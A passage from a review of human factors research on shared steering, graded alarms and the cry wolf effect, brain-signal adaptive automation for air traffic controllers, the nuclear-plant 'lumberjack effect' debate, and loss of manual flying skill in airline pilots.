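The longest of these experiments ran for a month. In *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers' Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System*, Muslim and Itoh (2021) had 42 people drive a simulator in four stages, the first without support. The system stiffened the wheel against some dangerous lane changes and overrode the driver when a vehicle was completely hidden in the blind spot. Collisions fell as soon as people began using it. Their trust in the system, understanding of it and driving improved in the later stages, after more experience and some training, though the experiment does not separate the effects of the two. The results suggest that feeling the forces is not enough to teach people what a system will do, at least when it sometimes resists them and sometimes overrides them. In earlier work from the same laboratory, drivers who misunderstood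 these different interventions had fought the system and crashed.

### Whether attention follows the hands

Most of these results concern steering, but the Delft experiment on switching guidance off also included a rough test of attention. Drivers clicked a button whenever a red square appeared on the screen. They responded in about 0.6 seconds with every kind of guidance and with none, and missed fewer than 1% of the squares. Seven minutes of guidance therefore neither worsened nor improved their responses measurably compared with unaided driving.

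Drivers usually noticed when continuous guidance stopped, but most did not notice the loss of guidance that acted only beyond the band, because it had rarely acted. Continuous force thus helps people keep track of whether the machine is working, which is one part of situation awareness, but it does not alert them to a pedestrian the machine has failed to detect.

Guidance may make it easier for drivers to look away from the road. Griffiths and Gillespie found in 2005 that it reduced the need to look at the road by about 29% and improved lane-following by at least 30%. Drivers could use the freed time to look for hazards or at a phone. When there were obstacles in the guided path in the same experiment, drivers hit more of them with guidance than without.

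Drivers also varied widely in how much torque they put on the wheel, which some cars treat as a sign of attention. In the Delft experiment, some people resisted the double-strength guidance while others almost let go. If they had let go completely, the guidance would have kept the car an average of 0.16 m from the lane centre, closer than people kept it when steering unaided. Petermeijer thought long use might produce drivers who are "hands-on" but "mind-off". He found it plausible that physical involvement keeps people mentally engaged, as Abbink claimed, but saw little evidence for it. Testing the claim would require drivers who had used the same automation for months, some sharing control with it and others trading control, and a hazard they could detect only by watching the road.

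## Theory and experiments on graded alarms

Shared control is meant to keep supervisors involved all the time. Alarms instead let supervisors attend to something else until they are needed, which works only if they respond to the alarm. Many systems give so many false alarms that people stop responding. Designers grade alarms to show which ones most need a response.

### Why an accurate alarm is usually wrong

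An alarm system compares a measurement with a threshold. In air traffic control, for example, a computer might predict how close two aircraft will pass and sound an alarm if the distance is below the threshold. Because predictions are uncertain, some pairs that set off the alarm would have passed safely, and these alarms are called false alarms. An alarm for a real danger is called a hit, and a real danger without an alarm is called a miss.

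A looser alarm threshold catches more dangers but produces more false alarms. Designers usually choose a loose threshold because a miss seems much worse than a false alarm.

As with the detector of disengaged supervisors, the share of signals that are true also depends on how often there is anything to detect, called the base rate. Let b be the base rate, h the hit rate (the share of dangers that set off the alarm) and f the false-alarm rate (the share of safe checks that set it off). Then

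share of alarms that are true = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f).

In a hypothetical example, danger is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and the alarm has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. In 100,000 checks there are 100 dangers, and the alarm catches 95 of them. It also sounds in 5% of the 99,900 safe checks, which is 4,995 times. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, about 1.9%, are true.

*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) made this argument about cars. Collisions are so rare that even a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate would mostly give false warnings.

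Laboratory alarms can hide the problem. Researchers measure how well an alarm separates danger from safety with d′, the number of standard deviations between its average reading in danger and its average reading in safety. The invented alarm has a d′ of about 3.3 if its readings follow bell curves. Several experiments described below used alarms with a d′ of only 1.7, yet 43% of their alerts were true because the experimenters made 30% of the checks dangerous.

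### Adding a second grade

Now suppose the designer keeps the original threshold and adds a stricter one above it, with a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. Readings above the stricter threshold set off an upper-grade alarm, and readings between the two thresholds set off a lower-grade one.

| Output in 100,000 checks | Dangerous checks | Safe checks | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
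| Single alarm | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| Upper grade | 70 | about 200 | 26% |
| Lower grade | 25 | about 4,795 | 0.5% |
| No alarm | 5 | 94,905 | 0.005% |

An upper-grade alarm is about 14 times as likely to be true as the old single alarm. A lower-grade alarm is much less likely to be true than the old one, but lower-grade alarms still cover about a quarter of the dangers that the system detects. If operators stop answering them, grading will only have shifted their neglect to the lower grade.

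Whether this is an improvement depends on how operators treated the single alarm. Those who ignored it and now answer the upper grade catch 70 dangers instead of none, but those who answered every alarm and now ignore the lower grade catch 70 instead of 95.

Ignoring the lower grade may also be reasonable. That grade produces about 192 false alarms for each true one, so responding to it is worthwhile only if missing a danger is more than about 192 times as bad as responding needlessly. A mid-air collision easily meets that threshold, but a spoiled batch of chemicals might not. The upper grade produces about 3 false alarms for each true one, which lowers the threshold to about 3 times.

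If everyone ignores the lower grade, the graded alarm works exactly like a two-state alarm with the stricter threshold. The extra grade is useful only if people treat it differently from both silence and a full alarm.

### Probability, time and severity

This arithmetic applies to likelihood alarms, which show how probable the danger is. Staged alarms, such as the escalating reminders in some partially automated cars, show how urgent the danger is, but in practice the two types overlap. An early collision warning is more likely to be unnecessary, because the car ahead may speed up again, so the first stage is usually also less certain.

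Other systems rank alarms by severity, meaning how much harm the problem would do if it were real. A possible engine fire ranks above a confirmed cabin light failure, even if the fire alarm is usually false.

All three schemes can use the same red and amber lights, so operators can mistake one scheme for another. An operator who reads amber as "probably a false alarm", when the designer meant "real but less harmful", will ignore alarms that are nearly always true.

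### Crying wolf

Researchers call the part of alarm fatigue that comes from false alarms, as opposed to true but unimportant ones, the cry wolf effect.

In an experiment by Getty and colleagues (1995), people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true but slowly when only 25% were (summarized in Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014, *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*).

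Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students showed probability matching, meaning they answered alarms roughly as often as they expected them to be true. The other 10% answered either all the alarms or none.

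Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, answering all of them is right 75% of the time. Matching, which means answering a random 75%, is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Matching may still feel like a sensible compromise to someone who doesn't want to ignore alarms altogether.

Manzey and colleagues found that apparent probability matching can also be an artifact of averaging. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They ordered chemicals by doing arithmetic, while a computer tested about six containers of the product a minute and showed a green or red light for each. The students could not inspect a container before deciding whether to repair it. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the red lights were correct, and the students knew the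 figures.

By the second half of the experiment, students answered on average about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and nearly all alarms when 70% or 90% were true. But few students behaved like the average. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 answered some, and 3 answered nearly all.

Bliss and colleagues had found far fewer people who answered all of the alarms or none of them. The difference may partly depend on whether people could check the alarms. Manzey and colleagues cite a later review by Bliss in which no more than 12% of people answered all or none when they could check, compared with up to 52% when they could not.

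Their second experiment let students look at the data behind an alarm, which greatly reduced the cry wolf effect. Making the check more laborious did not change this, but giving the students an additional task did affect how they responded. Being able to check may therefore help a busy supervisor less.

The reason for a false alarm also matters. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, compared random false alarms with unnecessary ones, which occur when the computer judges a situation dangerous and the driver does not. Both count as the same error in a percentage of true alarms, but they had different effects on drivers' trust and on whether drivers heeded the warnings.

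### Relying on silence

People can misuse an alarm system by ignoring its alarms, or by assuming that silence means safety and stopping their own checks for problems. Researchers call responding to alarms "compliance" and trusting silence "reliance". In theory, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance, though some experiments have found that false alarms reduce both.

A loose threshold makes silence a very reliable sign of safety. In the invented example, a danger is present in only about 1 of every 19,000 checks that raise no alarm, so a supervisor has little reason to look. Bainbridge worried about this situation when she asked who would notice that an alarm system had stopped working.

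The students in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues relied heavily on green lights and began to override them only when fewer than 80% were correct. This is understandable, since they could not inspect the containers and would have been guessing. We can therefore infer little from this about a controller who could look at the radar screen but doesn't.

Grading alarms should raise compliance with the upper grade and lower it with the lower grade. If the first threshold stays where it was, silence gives no more information than before. But if people treat the lower grade as silence, the checks they disregard contain 30 dangers instead of 5.

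Frequent lower-grade alarms might have the incidental benefit that a supervisor who normally gets several an hour could notice if they stopped, as drivers usually did when continuous steering guidance stopped. This is speculation, and it would not apply to a supervisor who had learned to ignore the alarms.

### Likelihood alarms in the laboratory

The idea of a likelihood alarm goes back to Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988). Their participants did a tracking task while deciding whether sets of four numbers came from a "signal" or "no-signal" condition. A simulated monitoring system helped with the numbers, using either colours or a synthetic voice.

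*Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into a Multi-Task Situations* (Colcombe, 2006) describes an experiment comparing a two-state alarm with a four-state alarm, which could indicate no signal, a possible signal, a likely signal or an urgent signal. The type of alarm made no difference to tracking, but when tracking was difficult, people judged the numbers better with the four-state alarm. The experiment had only four participants, so it showed little more than that the idea was worth pursuing.

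Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey later tested 60 people in the simulated chemical plant. Some had a two-state alarm, while others had a graded system with a red alarm for probable faults and an amber warning for possible ones. Both systems flagged the same number of containers, 43% of which were faulty. In the graded system, 88% of the red alarms and 29% of the amber warnings were true.

People with the two-state alarm answered about 70% of alarms, while those with the graded alarm answered 99% of red alarms and 31% of amber warnings. Grading reduced wrong decisions. It also improved performance on the ordering task, perhaps because people spent less time on repairs.

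Half of the participants could check a container before deciding whether to repair it. They checked 92% of the ordinary alarms and 92% of the amber warnings, but only 37% of the red alarms, and repaired the other containers with red alarms at once. Checking removed the difference in wrong decisions between the ordinary and graded alarms, but the graded alarm still left people more time for ordering. In this experiment, a check took one click and showed for certain whether the container needed repair. Checks in a real plant are seldom both so easy and so conclusive.

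*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) then tested whether more grades would help. The researchers assigned 44 students to a two-state, three-state or four-state alarm in the same plant, without the option to check.

| Alarm system | Output | Number in 100 containers | Share true | Number answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
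| Three states | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Three states | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four states | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Four states | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| Four states | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

The students made fewer wrong decisions with a three-state alarm than with a two-state one, and fewer still with four states. They made fewer needless repairs, but they did not significantly reduce the more dangerous error, missing faults. They also did no better at ordering with more states, unlike the people in the earlier experiment. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest this was because the students with the two-state alarm answered fewer alarms this time and so had more time for ordering.

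A rough calculation shows why misses hardly changed. If the students chose at random within each grade, they would have repaired about 16 of the 29 flagged faults with two states, 18 with three and 20 with four. Needless repairs would have fallen much more, from about 22 with two states to 10 with three and 9 with four. In the three-state system, about half of the flagged faults were in the yellow grade, where students answered fewer than a quarter of the warnings, so they now neglected mainly the lower grade, as in the invented example.

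### Whether the extra grades are needed

With the four-state alarm, students answered nearly all red alarms and most amber ones, and treated yellow almost like green. Wiczorek and colleagues noted that the students might in effect have been using a two-state alarm with a stricter threshold. If so, the designer could simply have raised the threshold of a two-state alarm.

The Berlin laboratory tested this by adding such an alarm to the comparison. It sounded only for containers that the four-state system would have marked red or amber, so it missed more faults than the other systems, but 69% of its alarms were true. Among 59 students, those using this alarm missed significantly fewer faults than those using any other system, including the graded ones. Everyone using it got the same score, evidently because they responded to every alarm and took no action when the light was green.

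People working with the alarm therefore missed fewer faults when the alarm itself missed more. The four-state alarm still gave better overall accuracy than the ordinary two-state alarm with the loose threshold, but the three-state alarm had no significant advantage.

This is the strongest evidence against using graded alarms to reduce the cry wolf effect, but it depends on the base rate. Faults were common enough in the experiment for a stricter threshold to make most alarms true. With danger in 1 of 1,000 checks, the stricter threshold in the invented example makes only 26% of alarms true, and many of the students in Manzey's experiments ignored alarms that were true about that often. Designers may also be unwilling to build an alarm that misses more dangers, since they could be blamed for the misses.

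### Student pilots who gained little

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports another pair of experiments, which found no overall benefit from grading. In each, twelve student pilots did a joystick task that stood in for flying while they watched a display of nearby traffic. A new aircraft appeared every 10 seconds, and about half were on course to come within three miles. An imperfect alert, either a coloured border or a voice, helped the pilots find these.

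The two-state alert signalled only a conflict. The three-state alert added a middle grade for aircraft that would pass at three or four miles, close to the limit. On average, the three-state alert did not help pilots detect conflicts faster or more accurately. In the first experiment, pilots responded faster with it when tracking was easy but more slowly when tracking was difficult. Their average tracking error was also higher with the three-state alert (282) than with the two-state alert (265). In the second experiment, visual three-state alerts slowed pilots' responses when tracking was difficult.

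The middle grade may have been the problem because about half of its alerts were true. Pilots could neither ignore nor trust them, so they had to look at the display and judge the hardest cases themselves. In the Berlin experiments, by contrast, the lowest warnings were mostly false, so people could save time by ignoring them. The middle grade also reflected how close an aircraft would pass, which makes it a less clear test of likelihood alarms.

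Wickens and Colcombe also changed the alert threshold between the two experiments. The alert produced equal numbers of misses and false alarms in the first experiment, and four false alarms for every miss in the second. Pilots detected conflicts much more accurately and tracked better with the second, looser threshold, presumably because they could rely more on the absence of an alert.

This result and the Berlin finding in favour of a strict threshold are both consistent with choosing the loosest threshold at which people still believe most alarms, though they seem to contradict each other. Conflicts were so common in Wickens and Colcombe's experiment that about 70% of the two-state alerts were still true at the looser threshold, almost the same share as for the Berlin laboratory's best alarm. Wickens and Colcombe warned against applying their result where real dangers are rare and most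 alerts are false.

Colcombe also reported, in the abstract of her four-experiment dissertation, that likelihood alerts did not make up for the effects of a looser threshold. In her experiments, however, pilots did worse on their other tasks when there were more false alarms, so the evidence on that point is inconsistent.

### Staged collision warnings

Lee, Hoffman and Hayes, in *Collision Warning Design to Mitigate Driver Distraction* (2004), tested a staged alarm on 40 drivers in a simulator. They call it a likelihood alarm, although its strength increased with the degree of threat. The drivers followed another car at 55 miles per hour while using a voice-controlled email system. The car ahead braked 21 times over three 15-minute drives, but only the last braking, at the end of the final drive, put them on course for a collision.

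Half of the drivers had a graded warning, which came on even for slight braking and grew stronger as the threat increased. One version was a sound that rose from 54 to 74 decibels, and another was a vibrating seat. The other drivers had a single-stage warning that came on only for severe braking. The graded group therefore received 21 warnings, most of them unnecessary, while the single-stage group received only 3.

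In the emergency, 3 of the 20 drivers with graded warnings crashed, compared with 7 of 20 in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, but there was no sign of a cry wolf effect, in which unnecessary warnings teach people to ignore the system. Such an effect should have made the graded group do worse. Drivers with graded warnings kept a larger safety margin when the car ahead braked severely, based on the smallest time to collision, which is a more sensitive measure than crash counts.

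Drivers with the graded warning also reacted mildly to unnecessary warnings. In the 276 cases where the car ahead braked but no response was needed, they braked in 7, and in 245 they slowed only about as much as lifting a foot off the accelerator would slow the car. Drivers with the single-stage warning braked in 14 of 280 such cases. The weak first warning seems to have prompted drivers to get ready without overreacting.

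But drivers with the graded warning also got an earlier warning, and an early single-stage warning might have protected them just as well. A third group with a single-stage warning that came on for slight braking would have separated the effect of grading from the effect of timing.

In a second experiment, 20 other drivers tried all four combinations of graded or single-stage warnings given by sound or seat vibration, and ranked them from 1 to 4, with 4 being the best.

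| Average rank for trust | Graded | Single-stage |
|---|---|---|
| Vibrating seat | 3.06 | 2.75 |
| Sound | 2.13 | 2.06 |

Lee and colleagues concluded that drivers trusted graded warnings more, but the choice between vibration and sound made a much bigger difference. They found no sign that the extra warnings annoyed people more. But each driver used the system for only about an hour, and Lee and colleagues cautioned that attitudes and performance might be quite different after months of use.

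## Simulator studies with professional operators

O'Hara and Higgins concluded in their 2020 review that adaptive automation generally improves performance and helps people understand the automation. Much of the evidence came from students doing simplified tasks, and professionals might respond differently. An air traffic controller with 20 years' experience may see at a glance that two aircraft are converging, which leaves more attention for checking the computer. But that controller also has more skill to lose, and habits that a changing division of work could disrupt.

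### Fourteen Italian controllers

In *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019) tested adaptive automation on 14 professional controllers from Italy's air navigation service. They supervised simulated traffic around Munich airport, with about 100 aircraft in each 45-minute scenario. At the high level of automation, the computer did most of the work, including resolving conflicts, and controllers were to step in only if aircraft were about to get too close. At the low level, controllers accepted each arriving aircraft, gave it speed and altitude instructions and resolved conflicts themselves.

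Each controller worked one scenario with automation fixed at the high level and one with adaptive automation, in random order. In the adaptive scenario, the system checked the controller's brain signals every five minutes. It lowered the automation if vigilance had been mostly low and raised it again if vigilance had been high. The automation could therefore change at most eight times in a scenario, which prevented the rapid switching that is a problem in systems with shorter time windows.

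The software fitted a separate model to each controller, whereas NASA's engagement index applied one formula to everyone. Before the experiment, each controller supervised highly automated traffic for 15 minutes. The researchers assumed that vigilance was high in the first five minutes and low in the last five, and the software learned to distinguish the two periods. A score near 1 meant the controller's brain signals resembled those from the first five minutes, and a score near 0 meant they resembled those from the last five.

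| Measure | Fixed high automation | Adaptive automation | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average vigilance score | 0.42 | 0.51 | Yes |
| Share of time at low vigilance | 0.60 | 0.39 | Yes |
| Fall in vigilance score from first 5 minutes to last 5 | 49.9% | 21.4% | Not tested |
| Eye fixations per second | 4.6 | 4.3 | Yes |
| Overall workload rating | 38 | 43 | No |

Controllers also looked at new aircraft slightly sooner in the adaptive scenario. They reported no significant difference in mind wandering on questionnaires. The researchers could not measure performance because the traffic was so highly automated that the controllers had almost nothing to do. The paper's abstract nevertheless lists performance among the measures that confirmed the benefit.

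### What the vigilance score measured

The vigilance score both triggered changes in the automation and served as the main outcome. If the low level of automation changed the controllers' brain signals for some reason other than vigilance, the score would still rise and the system would appear to work.

The calibration makes this a real possibility. The researchers asked the controller two questions about the traffic in the first five minutes, to raise vigilance, and none later. The model may have learned partly to recognize the brain activity of someone answering or expecting a question. At the low level of automation, the computer also displayed questions about the traffic on the screen.

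Those questions were one of nine differences between the two levels. The low level also enlarged the controller's sector and highlighted any aircraft that had flown 1.5 nautical miles since the controller last looked at it. The experiment therefore cannot show that returning tasks caused the effect. Highlighting and questions alone might have had as large an effect, and a designer could add both without changing who directs the traffic.

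The gaze results are no more decisive. Controllers will naturally look at new aircraft sooner if they have to accept each one by hand and a computer points out the ones they have neglected. The researchers had planned to treat more fixations per second as a sign of vigilance. When the adaptive scenario produced fewer, they suggested that the controllers were looking at each aircraft more carefully. That may be true, but it means they could have counted either result as a success.

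Di Flumeri and colleagues acknowledged that they needed a comparison with changes made at random times, which they expected to work less well. That expectation may be wrong, since students in Bailey's experiment whose switches were triggered by someone else's brain activity did about as well as those who triggered their own. A scenario with automation fixed at the low level would also have been useful. Four of the ten researchers worked for BrainSigns, a company with an interest in this kind of technology, which is another reason for an independent replication.

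Each scenario contained only a few conflicts, and the paper does not report how well the controllers handled them. The study is good evidence that such a system can run with working controllers for 45 minutes, but it does not show whether they would have caught a mistake by the automation any sooner.

### Help for controllers with too much to do

Other air traffic experiments used adaptive automation to relieve busy controllers. Hilburn, Jorna, Byrne and Parasuraman (1997) gave controllers a decision aid that suggested descent paths for arriving aircraft. Controllers' workload, measured physiologically, was lower when the aid came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always on. The comparison with fixed automation makes this useful evidence. But the aid was triggered by traffic alone, regardless of how the individual controller was coping, and lower workload does not show that the controllers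 would have noticed bad advice.

Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, used brain signals to trigger the automation instead. Their 12 participants were students finishing three years of controller training in Toulouse, and they already knew the simulator. Each worked two 15-minute scenarios that began with easy traffic and ended with hard traffic. In one scenario, whenever the brain signals indicated high workload, the screen hid aircraft that were irrelevant to the sector, suppressed all but critical alerts, highlighted the aircraft calling on the radio and made collision alerts more conspicuous.

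As intended, the help came on more often in hard traffic than in easy traffic. The brain-based workload index rose significantly from easy to hard traffic only without the help, and in hard traffic it was significantly lower with the help than without it. Trainees also completed on-screen actions, such as passing an aircraft to the next sector, faster with the help, after adjustment for the number of aircraft they had accepted. They rated their workload lower with the help, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.068).

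These results have some of the same weaknesses as the Italian ones. The index again both triggered the help and measured its effect, although here a separate measure of speed supported it. The software classified workload correctly only about 75% of the time on the calibration data. No condition kept the help on throughout, so the study did not test whether permanent help would work as well, which would make the electrodes unnecessary. Aricò and colleagues thought that permanent help might reduce workload too far, but it is hard to see why hiding irrelevant aircraft would leave a controller worse off in light traffic.

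In 2026 Veyrié, Hurter and colleagues reported on CODA, an adaptive digital assistant for air traffic controllers. They described adaptive automation as a way to handle changing demand while preserving controllers' engagement, awareness and authority. A system with all these aims has to do more than either experiment attempted, because it must relieve controllers when they are busy and re-engage them when they are bored, which require opposite changes to their work.

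### Nuclear crews and the missing trade-off

The lumberjack effect, in which more automation improves routine work but worsens the response to failure, is a main reason for wanting automation that varies. The evidence for it comes mostly from experiments on students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning noted that only four of the 18 experiments that Onnasch and colleagues pooled used participants who weren't students. Routine performance improved with the degree of automation in one of the four, which tested airline pilots, and got worse in another, which tested military personnel. The other two showed no correlation on any of the measures listed for them.

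However, the pooling method counts any difference that is not statistically significant as zero, and small experiments often produce such differences. Metzger and Parasuraman's 2005 study of air traffic controllers was one of the two studies without correlations. The controllers tended to do better by hand than with an aid that had become unreliable (p = 0.14), which is the direction the lumberjack effect predicts.

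Jamieson and Skraaning also reported their own evidence from full-scale simulators of nuclear control rooms in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018). In a 2009 experiment, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power, and the operators helped when systems failed. The operators had never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant, so the researchers expected them to fall out of the loop. They searched the performance data, recordings and interviews, and flagged 17 episodes in which the operators had probably fallen out of the loop and 127 in which they seemed to have kept up. After experts examined the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. The study was exploratory and tested only high automation, so it could not show whether the operators would have done better with less.

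Two experiments from 2002 varied the degree of automation in software that supports operators as they work through plant procedures. In the first, at the French utility EDF, more automation made routine work more efficient but had no significant effect on awareness, workload or the response to failures. Judging by the reported statistics, there were probably about six participants, most of them engineers rather than licensed operators. Participants worked alone and were free to ignore the software.

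The second experiment tested licensed crews under four arrangements, from manual procedures to highly automated ones. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) evidently reported this experiment in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. The crews' awareness improved as automation increased, contrary to the lumberjack effect, but the result was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). Neither workload nor the handling of failures changed significantly. Yet the operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties with more automation.

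### The reply from defenders of the lumberjack effect

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment had not tested their claim, because a valve in the plant failed while the procedure software kept working. Software that helps people manage faults should help more as it does more, as long as it does not itself fail. A proper test would have had the software suggest a wrong step or stop working.

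This is a fair objection to treating the result as a refutation, but applying it to every fault outside the automation would exclude too much. Real automation often fails because something it depends on has failed, as on Air France flight 447. The faults that matter are those that leave the supervisor without the automation's help or with misleading help. In the nuclear experiment, the crews seem to have kept useful help throughout.

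Wickens and colleagues also criticised the measure of awareness, which asked operators how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that the position of a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The operators also answered after the scenario ended, when they might already have worked out what had happened. The reported gain in awareness is therefore weak evidence that more automation kept the crews better informed while the fault developed.

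The study also had only eight crews, so a simple comparison of two arrangements had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference was at least about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. A smaller loss could go undetected even if it mattered a great deal in a nuclear plant. Every scenario also involved a valve that stayed open, so crews had good reason to expect the fault after the first scenario.

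The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the two sides of the trade-off. In earlier tables, Jamieson and Skraaning had listed what appears to be the same experiment as showing no effect on routine performance, which suggests that even they found it hard to say which side they had measured.

Wickens and colleagues also thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed the operators' own ratings too readily, since the ratings were consistent with the lumberjack effect and directly relevant to it. But such ratings can mislead, as when Willems and Truitt's controllers did not notice that monitoring had reduced their awareness.

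In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the criticisms, kept their conclusion and continued to warn designers that evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work was lacking. They are right that the evidence is lacking, but their experiment does not show that professionals are immune, because it was too small and the failures it tested were too unlike a failure of the software. Whether they are immune matters for adaptive automation, because a plant has much less reason to keep changing the degree of automation if skilled crews can use a high degree without becoming worse at handling failures.

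### When students can stand in for professionals

Work at a test facility of the US nuclear regulator suggests that, for some purposes, students are adequate substitutes for professional operators. *Novices as models of expert operators* concluded that novices can help identify workload-related safety concerns in nuclear plants, but it left automation to future research. A task that overloads a novice in a simplified control room may well strain an expert in a real one. It is less obvious that a novice's lapses in monitoring predict an expert's, because the expert knows far more about where to look and which readings are suspicious.

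The engine-gauge experiments are one of the few comparisons of pilots and non-pilots on the same task. Automation harmed the pilots' monitoring much less than the non-pilots', so expertise reduced the problem in that case but did not remove it. However, watching four gauges is not much like a pilot's actual job.

Even with the right participants, laboratory results may not carry over to a real workplace, because the automation there is hard to rank by degree. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check how experts had classified the degree of automation in six nuclear scenarios from a 1998 experiment. They measured how many automatic devices were active, how long they were active, and how often operators stepped in. They could justify almost any ranking of the scenarios, depending on the formula they used.

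Airlines have had similar trouble. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a US aviation working group which found that several airlines had adopted strict definitions of levels of automation and later dropped them. Pilots select the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features separately and in different combinations, which do not fall on a single scale from less to more automation. An experimenter can tell a computer to move from Level 2 to Level 0, but the designer of an adaptive cockpit would have to decide which features to return to the pilot, and in what order.

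## Studies of manual skill over months and years

The choice of which tasks to return to a pilot depends partly on which skills fade without use. Short laboratory sessions cannot show this. In the engine-gauge experiments, ten-minute manual periods improved people's monitoring for a while, but watching gauges takes hardly any skill that could fade. The evidence comes from people who have worked with automation for months or years, mostly airline pilots and, more recently, doctors who use AI to look for growths in the bowel.

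### What pilots forget

Flying on instruments requires hand-and-eye skill to read the dials and move the controls accurately. It also requires cognitive skill to remember procedures, keep track of the aircraft's position, do mental arithmetic and recognise when something is wrong.

In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and retested them after four months without flying. Their hand-and-eye skill held up well, but their cognitive skill had deteriorated significantly. US rules follow the same pattern, according to *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014). A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight without passengers, but the limit for flying on instruments is six months.

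Airline pilots fly hundreds of hours a year but spend most of that time supervising automation. Casner and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US carriers in a NASA simulator. The pilots had an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours. A second pilot carried out their orders but gave no advice.

To test hand-and-eye skill, the researchers had the pilots follow a programmed route with less and less automation. With everything automated, the pilots missed 8% of their assigned speeds by more than 10 knots during the arrival. They missed 23% when they flew by hand with the flight director, a display that shows which way to move the controls, and 15% when they flew without it. These differences were not statistically significant, and only one pilot left the assigned course during an arrival. Casner and colleagues concluded that hand-and-eye skill was rusty but largely intact, although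 only 2 of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with all the automation off.

Partial automation was sometimes worse than none. When pilots flying by hand broke off a landing and climbed away, they missed 38% of their assigned speeds with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but only 6% without them. An adaptive system could create the same combination if it returned only the steering to the pilot.

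### Losing track of the flight

The pilots did much worse at the mental tasks. A computer normally tracks a 747's position, shows it on a map and moves on to the next leg of the route by itself. Casner and colleagues took the computer away and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons, which all of them had learned early in their training but none had practised recently.

Almost all the pilots could still operate the equipment and reach the beacon. But only 1 of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Casner and colleagues traced the more serious errors to pilots not checking the chart, working out where they were or deciding what to do next.

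The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that would have announced the failures.

| Faulty instrument | Pilots who remarked on a problem | Pilots who checked other instruments | Pilots who followed the fault into trouble | Pilots who diagnosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 (wrong altitude) | 13 |
| Heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 (wrong heading) | 9 |
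| Every airspeed display | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 (stall warning) | 15 |

Pilots evidently had to do more than notice the problem. All five who did not check another altimeter strayed from their altitude. In the airspeed failure, half of the pilots resolved the problem after at most 2 stall warnings, while the other half had 4 to 13.

Casner and colleagues thought that pilots might keep their cognitive skills by following the computer's work closely, which would make supervision a form of practice. They asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. The pilots were thinking about something else 20% of the time with the automation on and 7% of the time when they flew by hand without the flight director. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (0.76).

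These correlations are weak support for the idea. With only 16 pilots, a measured correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Easily distracted pilots might also have been poor navigators all along. The whole study is further limited because nobody had tested these pilots before their years with automation. Casner and colleagues inferred the loss from the pilots' accounts of thorough early training. The 1971 experiment included a test before the break and found a similar pattern, which makes the inference more believable.

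### Recent practice and precise flying

Other studies have found that hand-and-eye skill also fades. Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* measured how far airline pilots strayed from the radio beams that mark the path down to a runway. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision significantly better than total flying experience or time since flight school did.

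Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues also found an effect of practice in an earlier paper, *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (2014). They tested 57 Airbus pilots with very different amounts of practice and training on a 45-minute approach and landing. Ebbatson, Harris, Huddlestone and Sears (2010) also linked pilots' handling to their recent manual flying, using a harder test with one failed engine and a crosswind.

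The findings of Haslbeck and Hoermann and those of Casner and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter operationally, such as straying 300 feet from an assigned altitude, while Haslbeck and Hoermann averaged every deviation. A pilot can become noticeably less precise and still stay within those limits.

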